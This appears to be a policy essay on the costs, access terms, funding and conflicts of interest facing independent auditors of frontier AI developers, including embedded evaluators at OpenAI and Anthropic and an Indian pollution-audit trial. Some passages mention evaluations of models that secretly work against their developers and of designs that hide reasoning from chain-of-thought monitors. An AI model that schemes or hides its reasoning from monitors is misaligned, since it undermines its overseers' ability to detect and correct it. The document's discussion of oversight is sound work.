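The cost of timing a task depends on how many successful attempts the auditor wants, the share of attempts that succeed, the hours each attempt takes and the hourly pay. Suppose the auditor wants three successes on a 40-hour task and half of all attempts succeed. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, the auditor needs to pay for six attempts, or 240 hours. METR assumed a rate of $150 an hour for skilled work in its study of language-model training, according to The Decoder. At that rate, timing the task costs $36,000, not including the cost of writing it.

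On the same assumptions, timing METR's other 26 long tasks would cost about $374,000 if they averaged 16 hours each. Philanthropists have sometimes given less than that for such work, though it isn't an enormous sum for the field. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a grant of $70,000, part of which was for a tournament to measure how well human mathematicians did on some of Epoch's problems. The whole grant would pay for timing fewer than two of the 40-hour tasks.

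The cost also grows with the models' abilities. The length of task that the best models can complete has recently doubled about every four months, or eightfold in a year. If auditors' tasks had to lengthen at the same rate, a 40-hour task would become a 320-hour task after a year, and the cost of timing it would rise from $36,000 to $288,000. Each attempt would take a person eight working weeks, and few professionals can leave their jobs for that long. The developer might also release a better model before the results came in.

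Auditors will therefore probably have to rely more on estimates. They could ask several experts to guess how long a task would take, then check the guesses against a few measured times. This would be much cheaper, but auditors would have to report more uncertainty in their conclusions.

### Which costs auditors can share

Auditors can share what they make once and use on many models, but they can't easily share work that depends on one developer's systems, staff or records.

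| Cost | Example | Can auditors share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for a test | Up to $20,400 for one pass through 68 problems | Only if they rely on one another's results |
| Test material | $50,000 to $100,000 for one unpublished software flaw | Yes, but wider use makes leaks more likely |
| Specialist staff | Up to $503,000 a year for one person | For building common tests, but not for examining a particular company |
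| Human comparison data | About $36,000 to time one 40-hour task | Yes, for as long as the task stays useful |

The Erdős benchmark shows how testers can save money by sharing tools and problems. Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of the formal problem statements from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. They built the test agent with Inspect, UK AISI's free framework, and checked the proofs with a program from the organisation that develops Lean. Epoch has published the code and the problems, so another tester could repeat the exercise for little more than the cost of the runs. Safety tests are harder to share because a public test of hacking or weapons knowledge could help attackers.

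Sharing tests would help new firms most. Suppose a set of tests costs $1 million to build and lasts a year. A new firm that does two audits a year would pay $500,000 per audit, while an established firm that does ten would pay $100,000. If the two firms shared one set and split the cost evenly across their twelve audits, both would pay about $83,000 per audit.

The established firm might still refuse to share its tests. If sharing made them leak and halved their useful life, the cost per audit would double to about $167,000, and the firm would do better by keeping them private. A single trusted body, such as a government institute, could get around this by holding the tests and running them for any auditor. Epoch AI already does something similar on a small scale. It sells access to the programs that check answers to its open problems and uses the proceeds to expand the benchmark. It says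 that anyone can buy access but that only OpenAI has.

Public computing power would let a new firm do the runs an audit needs without first raising hundreds of thousands of dollars, though it wouldn't reduce their number. Auditors could do fewer runs if they published their results for others to use, but they would then lose the benefit of a second, independent test.

### Who bears the costs now

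Donors pay for most of METR's staff, and AI developers provide much of its computing. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens" from them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have supplied access and tokens. Depending on such gifts carries risks. Governments also contribute a little, with UK AISI donating to METR and the European AI Office paying it for technical advice.

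Funding for shared tests comes from several sources. OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, a grant from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences supported the newer set of open problems, which Epoch itself owns. Gundlach and colleagues say high costs have also pushed some benchmarking towards private companies such as Artificial Analysis, which can afford to test many models but doesn't publish all its cost data.

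Free credits probably cost a developer less than their stated value, because list prices normally include a profit margin. The $400,000 of credits that OpenAI gave METR's team for the Hugging Face investigation would have been a large expense for a charity paying those prices. Credits may therefore be one of the cheapest ways to pay for an auditor's computing, but only for auditors that a developer has agreed to work with.

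## Access to the developer as a barrier to new auditors

By early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both opened their offices to outside evaluators. The two companies picked the evaluators themselves, mostly organisations they had worked with before. This supports the view that a new auditor depends on a developer's permission. Cost matters again once an auditor is inside, because a developer holds far more evidence than a small team can read.

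### How developers rationed access

Before the embedded arrangements, developers invited a few groups to test a model shortly before its release. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI names METR, Apollo Research, the testing company Pattern Labs and the US and UK government institutes as its outside testers. METR and Apollo are also among the four organisations OpenAI chose for embedded work in November 2026.

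An invitation often came with little time. Some testers told Axios in the summer of 2026 that they were getting far less time with a new model than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often had to share a single connection to the model, with a cap on how much text it would process. Under such a cap, the number of test runs each tester can finish is roughly:

runs = (minutes available × tokens per minute) / (testers sharing × tokens per run)

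Suppose four testers equally share a connection that handles 200,000 tokens a minute, and each run uses a million tokens. Each tester can finish 360 runs in five days. METR's time-horizon measurements take about 1,000 runs, which would take a tester two weeks at this rate. Unlimited money and free AI labour would not make the tester any faster, because the connection limits the number of runs.

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that evaluators often also lack information about the model, which makes their results less rigorous. The researchers found no common framework for how much access an evaluator should get.

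A few organisations got much more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, with their unedited chains of thought, and confidential information about how it used and monitored AI. METR could publish only the confidential facts that the developers approved. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic also showed METR five passages cut from the public version of a risk report and a draft of its own internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions.

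### Evaluators inside the company

The terms of the first embedded arrangements differ a great deal.

| Arrangement | Staff | Duration | Access | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | One from each | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Broad public summary; OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions |
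| Apollo at OpenAI | Six | Four months, agreed in November 2026 | Selected models, training records and approved staff | Two public reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential details, and Apollo may explain how this affects its conclusions |
| Faculty at Anthropic | A "dedicated team" | Both companies plan to invest over five years | "Comparable to an employee's", in principle | Unsettled when Anthropic announced the partnership in September 2026 |
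| METR at Anthropic | Six | From October 2026 | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | No veto; Anthropic may require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public |

In the first pilot, METR and Redwood Research tested how well OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. The broadcaster CNA reports that the two researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that stayed on the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a summary. METR's separate investigation of the Hugging Face incident started with only two days on site and reached six because OpenAI invited the team back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

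OpenAI's agreements of 16 November, which Zvi quotes at length, each cover a narrow subject. Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is smaller than METR proposed.

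The other two assessors are the research labs Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of its findings. Zvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

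Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, Accenture's AI business Faculty, on 18 September. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises that embedded evaluators will be able to watch models during training, follow decisions about their release and speak directly to employees, but says many details were not yet settled. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the partnership isn't exclusive and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers.

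A month later, METR received more access than Faculty. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Only customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits. Anthropic said its partnerships with other evaluators were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights, so Faculty's team may not yet have had the access promised in September.

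Anthropic is sorting its evaluators into three tiers. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. Third-tier evaluators also get employee-like access, and METR is the only organisation in that tier.

### The promise of "employee-like access"

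Critics say the November agreements fall well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman pledged in September 2026. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

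Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

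Zvi's main objection is that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An audit is meant to check this, so even excellent reports from all four would leave a large gap.

OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. There is some evidence that the relationships are already deepening. The first pilot provided about six person-weeks of work, while six Apollo staff working full time for four months would provide more than 100. Apollo can also explain the effect of redactions, an improvement on the pilot. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access.

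The lack of standards is a weaker excuse for OpenAI's narrower access terms. Anthropic had no standards to follow either when it gave METR's team far wider access a month earlier. OpenAI could have copied Anthropic's terms or explained why it didn't.

### Leaks and the dismissals at OpenAI

Developers have reason to be careful, since an evaluator who learns how one company builds its models may later work for a rival. This fear is strongest for model architectures, which Anthropic withholds even from METR. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries about such leaks but tries to share details of an architecture when the safety question justifies it.

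Sometimes an auditor needs the information that the developer most wants to protect. For example, some researchers worry about new designs in which a model does more of its reasoning internally and writes less of it down. An auditor who relies on reading the chain of thought needs to know whether the next model will use such a design, but competitors would also like to know.

The risk of leaks was central to a dispute at OpenAI. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the week before. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's Hugging Face investigation. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI says all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it didn't dismiss them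 for raising safety concerns.

The researchers reject this. Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him because of how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says he understood OpenAI to be implying that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies.

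*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI suspected the three of passing secrets about model designs to an outside safety researcher. Some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with him on Signal, an app OpenAI hadn't approved for this. OpenAI says using Signal wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Balesni says the company's investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, as the suspected source of a leak to the press. Greenblatt denies it, and METR has since hired him.

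Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her she was dismissed for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had no problem with the access itself.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. Whichever is right, the dismissals could affect auditors. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties, and he wants clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. He is hardly neutral, but it would be natural for employees to become more cautious after seeing the company's contact with METR lose his job. A new auditor would probably be affected most, since it has no existing relationships with staff and would depend on whichever employees the company selected.

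### Why developers choose auditors they know

A developer may prefer a familiar auditor even if a newcomer charges much less, because it may think the newcomer is more likely to cause a costly leak. Suppose a leak would cost the developer $1 billion, and it thinks a familiar auditor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one and an unknown firm has a 1 in 100 chance. The expected loss is $1 million with the familiar auditor and $10 million with the newcomer. The $9 million difference is 15 times the $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues give as the upper cost of an AAL-1 audit, so on these invented figures the developer would reject the newcomer even if it worked for free.

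Previous work with a developer is one way to earn this trust. In its first year, Apollo Research tested an OpenAI service for customising models before the service launched. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) presents joint research by the two organisations on models that secretly pursue their own aims. Apollo also tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the year before METR staff moved into the company, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

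Accenture's route was more commercial. Accenture and Anthropic announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture also points to Faculty's record of testing models for leading AI labs. A start-up can't easily match either advantage. But close business ties can count against an evaluator. In a letter on 18 September, more than 100 researchers called for embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the developers (The Straits Times, *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*).

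New auditors may have less need for their own secure facilities if they work inside the developer. An auditor that receives secret files at its own office has to protect them there, which is a large fixed cost for a new firm. In the embedded arrangements with METR, OpenAI and Anthropic supplied the devices and the workspace. Embedding could therefore make it cheaper to start an audit firm, as long as a developer is willing to admit the firm's staff.

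Staffing is harder. METR's six-person team at Anthropic works separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. The team makes up about 17% of METR's reported staff of 35. A firm of eight that assigned six people to such a team would have only two left to serve another developer. It could work for just one developer, which might ease fears of leaks, but then it would depend entirely on that client.

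Newer organisations can start evaluating Anthropic through its first tier of access. Clubic reports that newer partners begin with less access and less freedom to publish while Anthropic checks whether they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills. SecureBio published a pilot review of one Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the next. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio wider access afterwards. However, a first-tier evaluator needs Anthropic's permission to publish the work that would prove its independence to others.

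A new firm can also build a record by reviewing published documents, which it can do without an invitation from the developer. *Review of the CB risk determination* examines Anthropic's judgement about the chemical and biological risks of its model Mythos 5.1. The reviewers could criticise the reasoning, but much of the evidence was subjective or confidential, so they called for a third party to see the underlying data. A firm can demonstrate its expertise through such reviews, but not its ability to keep information confidential.

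### Where cost still matters

An auditor can examine only the evidence that the developer will share and that the auditor can afford to analyse. Before auditors were embedded in developers, access was often the tighter limit. METR isn't short of money, for example, but it still didn't get to carry out the broader assessment it had proposed to OpenAI.

For auditors inside Anthropic, the limit may now be labour. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to use most of its capacity keeping up with training records, incident reports and test results. Krell's company sells security services, but his point is fair. It is also the best argument for AI tools, because a small team with good tools could read much more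 of this material.

Auditors would still need the developer's permission to use their AI tools. If they have to work on the developer's devices, the developer can decide what software they may install and which AI models may read its files. A start-up whose main advantage is its own auditing software would also have to negotiate permission to use it.

Money can also help a firm get access. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, which very few start-ups could match. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight. The first arrangements give some reason for that worry, since METR is embedded in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

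### Standard terms

Standard terms of access would spare a new firm from negotiating each contract from scratch. OpenAI agreed to different terms with each of its four assessors, and Balesni recalls watching auditors bargain with the company over small improvements to access. An established auditor can spend months negotiating, but a start-up may run out of money before it reaches an agreement.

Evaluators wrote AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's first standard, so it can't by itself require a developer to give anyone access. It would have more effect if developers put it into their contracts, or if customers and insurers ignored audits that didn't meet it.

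METR proposed further terms in October 2026, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about both redactions and limits on access. The Apollo agreement, signed a month later, partly meets the term on openness, because it lets Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions. The agreement doesn't seem to allow private interviews with whichever staff Apollo chooses.

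Evaluators could get better terms by refusing weak ones together, but newcomers have the most reason to accept weak terms anyway. A firm with no clients may sign a contract that METR would reject, to get its first audit. Even a standard that every developer adopted would determine only what an auditor gets after a developer invites it. The standard could also make entry harder if it required expensive security checks before a firm could start.

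### Working under a lead auditor

Small firms could enter as subcontractors. The lead auditor would negotiate access and be responsible for security, while the newcomer supplied a particular skill, such as testing for biological risks. The newcomer wouldn't have to audit the whole company, and after a few successful jobs it would have a record to show other developers.

METR did something similar for the Hugging Face investigation when it contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the records, which shows that an outsider can gain access under another organisation's agreement. But the later accusations against him show why a lead auditor might hesitate to bring one in. The lead auditor could lose its own access if a subcontractor leaked information, or was even suspected of it, so it will probably prefer people it already knows.

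Subcontracting doesn't remove the developer's control either. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' research teams. A developer that distrusts a small firm can reject its staff one by one. The lead auditor also has little reason to help a subcontractor become a competitor, and may keep the relationship with the developer to itself. Subcontracting seems more likely to create specialist suppliers than new lead auditors.

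### AI summaries of secret material

The AI summaries that Brundage and colleagues propose might work as follows:

1. The auditor and the developer agree on an AI model, a set of files and the kinds of questions the auditor may ask.
2. The model reads the files on the developer's own computers.
3. The auditor sends its questions, and the model drafts answers.
4. The developer checks the answers for secrets and passes them on, marking anything it removes.

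Yes-or-no answers from the developer would suit narrow questions. For example, an auditor could ask whether a new architecture reduces the amount of reasoning that a model writes down, without learning how the architecture works. Each answer contains at most one bit of information, so 50 of them reveal far less than a single design document. Some answers would still be valuable to a rival, and the developer would probably refuse to give those.

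The auditor would also have to trust the answers. When METR's AI agents made mistakes in the Hugging Face investigation, the team could check the original transcripts, which an auditor that sees only summaries can't do. Such an auditor would need evidence that the developer had supplied the right files and hadn't instructed the model to leave anything out.

A trusted third party could help by comparing some of the answers with the original files. If 5% of the answers are wrong and the third party checks 20 at random, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one error. If only 1% are wrong, the chance falls to 18%, and the third party would have to check about 300 answers to raise it to 95%. A government institute or an evaluator that already works inside the company could do this. The new auditor would rely on an established one for part of its evidence, but it could still choose the questions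 and reach its own conclusions.

Even accurate summaries cover only what the auditor thinks to ask about. Von Arx says that employees help evaluators by pointing out what they have missed. An auditor could use AI summaries to check a specific claim, such as whether a company ran every safety test it said it had. But to find a problem that nobody has mentioned, the auditor would still need to talk to staff and look through the files itself.

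## Who pays the auditor

A new auditor that has persuaded a developer to give it access still needs an income. Fees from the developer give it a reason to soften its findings, but without them it has to find donors, a government or other customers, which is hard for an unknown firm.

Suppose a softer report would raise the chance of keeping a client by *d*, and future work for that client is worth *V* in profit. The chance that somebody exposes the softening is *q*, and exposure would cost the auditor *L*. Softening pays if:

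*d* × *V* > *q* × *L*

As an invented example, if a soft report raises the chance that a developer renews the auditor's contract from 60% to 90%, and the future work is worth $1 million, softening the report is worth $300,000 on average. An established firm with $5 million of other business to lose would expect to lose money by softening if the chance of exposure was above 6%. For a start-up with only $1 million to lose, that threshold is 30%. Outsiders might therefore trust a newcomer less when the developer pays, even if its staff are honest.

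### What Anthropic, OpenAI and METR do

Anthropic chose Accenture as an embedded evaluator and pays it directly, an arrangement known as auditee pays. According to CNBC (2026), Anthropic justified this by citing the urgency of the work and said, "Long-term, we think funding should come from pooled or government sources."

Accenture can survive without Anthropic's evaluation fees, which should make it harder to pressure than a start-up. But it also has other business with Anthropic, so a harsh report could cost it more than the fees. Koivula and Tlaie cite the best-known precedent, Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

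OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors in money, credits for using its models, or both, though some decline, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OpenAI says payment never depends on the results. That policy rules out the most direct financial pressure, but OpenAI can still hire a different assessor next time. In sample contract terms published with the policy, OpenAI calls the assessor a "Supplier" and requires the assessor to get its written approval before publishing.

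It is not fully clear which of the four assessors that OpenAI signed up in November 2026 receive a fee. The accounts by Zvi and ITPro concentrate on scope and access, so the best guide is each assessor's general policy:

- **METR:** almost certainly no fee. METR's *Featured Research* says of its risk assessments that METR "does not accept compensation for this work".
- **Apollo Research:** probably a fee. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that it generally asks for a fair market price. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome, and separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates.
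- **Transluce and Goodfire:** unclear. Zvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An assessor that hoped for such an offer would have far more at stake than a fee.

In 2026, Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* also advertises a product called Watcher, which monitors AI agents. Income from a product could make an evaluator less dependent on any one developer's fees, unless the developers are also the main buyers.

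METR's "no compensation" rule doesn't cover the free model access that developers give it, although OpenAI counts free credits as compensation. Credits are a weaker incentive than cash, since METR can't use them to pay salaries or rent. But much of its research would become expensive or impossible without them, and Barnes has listed free access among the incentives that could conflict with METR's independence.

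In the same post, Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from developers' employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half its funding. METR says it now refuses any donation made by an employee of a frontier AI company or at an employee's direction.

### Donors and what they own

Few large donors support AI safety work. The newsletter essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that 30% to 40% of the field's tracked funding comes through one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Its main funder is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The essay contradicts itself about what its $336 million total covers, so the percentage is only a rough guide.

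An organisation with few donors can lose its income quickly. Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, a year in which it spent $2.9 million. The drop may partly reflect the timing of large grants, but a new firm without Redwood's savings would have had to close. A new firm might also fail to get its first grant. The founder of Coordinal Research, a small AI safety organisation, wrote in 2026 that there was "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". Coefficient Giving had turned down his request for $1 million.

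Critics also object that some donors own shares in the companies under assessment. In September 2026 the Substack author Kevin Bass claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares indirectly fund METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports two replies but didn't verify the claim. Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, says the shares didn't literally go to his organisation.

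METR's published donor list, which is incomplete, includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, but METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. The list does include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended METR to donors. One of the fund's current backers is Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor who led the company's $124 million funding round in 2021.

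The sums are large enough to take the objection seriously. Protos cites a Forbes estimate that the Moskovitz holding was up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth about $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation. If a damning audit lowered that valuation by 1%, a holding of that size would lose about $77 million, more than the $71 million in commitments METR announced in August 2026.

A motive to interfere isn't evidence of interference, though. Holden Karnofsky co-founded the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, but *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job had influenced the grantmaker's decisions. SaferAI, a ratings group funded mainly by Tallinn, has lowered Anthropic's safety score three times but still ranks the company first, so its record doesn't show whether funding has influenced its ratings.

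This problem may grow, because in January 2026 Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, without naming recipients. METR's rule would stop them from donating directly to METR while they work at Anthropic, but it is less clear how an evaluator should treat a grant from a fund that has mixed their money with other people's.

Evaluators can also have conflicts that don't involve money. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably fail the independence rules for accountants. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points to people who move between developers, donors and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum.

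*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the forum's standard, AEF-1, allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Evaluators could fix much of this cheaply by asking large donors to declare such holdings and publishing the answers. The paper also argues that AEF-1 can't address an evaluator's fear of losing future access, and more disclosure wouldn't help.

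### A trial with pollution auditors

The best experimental evidence on paying auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, India. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years. Plants with high pollution potential had to hire and pay a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator.

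The existing system had sensible rules. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could decertify those that filed false reports. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were evidently making up at least part of their data.

The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose about half for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

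1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year (about $900). Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of each auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges weren't allowed to audit these plants themselves, so they weren't competing for the work.
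4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To check the accuracy of audits under the old system, the researchers also sent the colleges to some of the plants under that system. They found that 29% of audits there falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract the regulator's attention than a suspiciously low one.

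Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading falsely as within the limit, a fall of 23 percentage points. They also reported pollution levels 50% to 70% higher than auditors under the old system did, relative to the colleges' readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these same firms reported more honestly under the new system's incentives.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the others. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

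The trial tested all four parts as a package, so nobody can tell from it how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If a plant can still choose its auditor, a reputation for leniency stays valuable even when somebody repeats the readings. If nobody repeats them, an auditor can take both the higher fee and a bribe. And a randomly assigned auditor will skip measurements if the fee doesn't cover them. The researchers have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped.

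### How much of this applies to AI

The Gujarat trial is strong evidence that an auditor's incentives can overwhelm formal rules. Koivula and Tlaie want AI assessors to rotate between developers, but Gujarat already had auditor rotation and its audits were still badly corrupted. A very low audit price was also a warning sign. If AI tools make audits cheaper, clients will need some way to tell a firm that has automated its checks from one that has skipped them.

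Random assignment would be harder with only a few developers to audit. In the trial's first year, 42 audit firms were available for hundreds of plants. If four approved AI auditors shared five developers, an auditor would return to the same developer every four years on average, so it would have some reason to stay on good terms. The developer might also be the most likely next employer for the auditor's staff. And a randomly assigned auditor would still need the developer's cooperation.

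Inspectors would also have to choose differently which fifth of the work to repeat. An auditor in Gujarat who faked ten readings had an 89% chance that at least one would be checked. An auditor of AI developers might do only two audits a year, and if an inspector picked one audit in five, there would be a 64% chance that neither was checked. Repeating a fifth of the findings in every audit would be better. AI tools could make this affordable for test results, but judgements about a company's culture or decision-making are much harder to repeat.

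The fall in pollution may not carry over to AI either, because plants in Gujarat knew that the regulator could fine them or cut off their electricity. Pollution auditors were also ordinary businesses, whereas many AI evaluators joined the field because they worry about the technology. This concern may make them harder to corrupt, but relying on it would be risky as commercial firms enter.

### Other ways to pay

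| Who pays | Who selects the auditor | Effect on a new firm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | Income from the first contract, if a developer will hire it | Strict auditors can lose clients |
| Donors | Donors choose whom to fund; the developer chooses whom to admit | It needs a grant before it has a record | Few large donors, some with stakes in developers |
| All developers, through a compulsory levy | An industry body | Steadier demand, if the body will consider unknown firms | The biggest payers may control the body |
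| A regulator's fund | The regulator | It can get work without courting developers | Needs a law and a secure budget |
| Koivula and Tlaie's pooled fund | An independent non-profit | Protection from any one client, but it must already have a track record | Developers can refuse to contribute |
| Insurers | The insurer, or the developer from an approved list | A route in for specialists that insurers trust | Rare, widespread disasters are hard to price |
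| Business customers | A group of customers, or the developer on their behalf | Demand for audits of particular uses | Each customer would rather let others pay |

Koivula and Tlaie propose that top AI companies pay into a fund in proportion to their capital spending on general-purpose AI. They suggest a rate of 0.05%, which they estimate at about $10 million to $50 million per company. If only five companies joined and each paid $10 million, the fund could buy more than 80 AAL-1 audits a year at Brundage and colleagues' upper estimate of $600,000 per audit. The formula might need adjusting for developers that rent most of their computing power, because their own capital spending could be low.

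In this proposal, the non-profit running the fund would select and pay the assessors, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. It isn't clear who would enforce those sanctions against a company that could leave the fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would provide the first money, so the fund would have to show that its founders didn't control it.

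Koivula and Tlaie suggest that assessors should have a record of red-teaming and strong security. These requirements are reasonable, but they could keep out new firms. If the fund is the main customer and hires only firms with a record, a start-up can't build one. The fund could reserve some small jobs for new firms or let them work beside an experienced assessor.

A compulsory levy would prevent developers from opting out, and a regulator's fund would also take the choice of auditor away from the industry. Of the options in the table, the regulator's fund is closest to the Gujarat system, but the researchers in Gujarat raised the money themselves, so they didn't test whether companies would accept a charge. Such reforms are rare. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no law that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors. In the United States, three former heads of the financial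 regulator supported compulsory rotation of company auditors after Enron, but Congress didn't require it.

Insurers have reason to want accurate audits because they pay when something goes wrong. Koivula and Tlaie point to Germany, where a fatal boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865 led more than 20 entrepreneurs to set up an association that inspected and insured boilers. The association grew into the TÜV inspection companies. But boilers fail one at a time, so an insurer can learn how often to expect a claim. A flaw in a widely used AI model could produce thousands of claims at once. Koivula and Tlaie think insurance will work only if the law makes clear who is liable for the damage.

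Credit ratings offer some evidence for having customers pay. Duflo and colleagues cite research comparing two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency and investors paid the other, and the ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. An AI developer's business customers might get franker audits if they paid for them, but they would mostly care about risks to themselves. A bank might pay to learn whether a model leaks client data but have little interest in whether it could help somebody make a weapon.

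Donors or a pooled fund could start smaller by paying a second firm to recheck a sample of the findings in audits that developers already buy. This would raise the chance of exposing a lenient report without changing who pays for the main audit. A new firm could do the rechecking with a small team if the developer let it see the same evidence. The second firm shouldn't also be bidding for the original auditor's contract, because it would then profit from finding fault.

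## How laws, licences and liability shape entry

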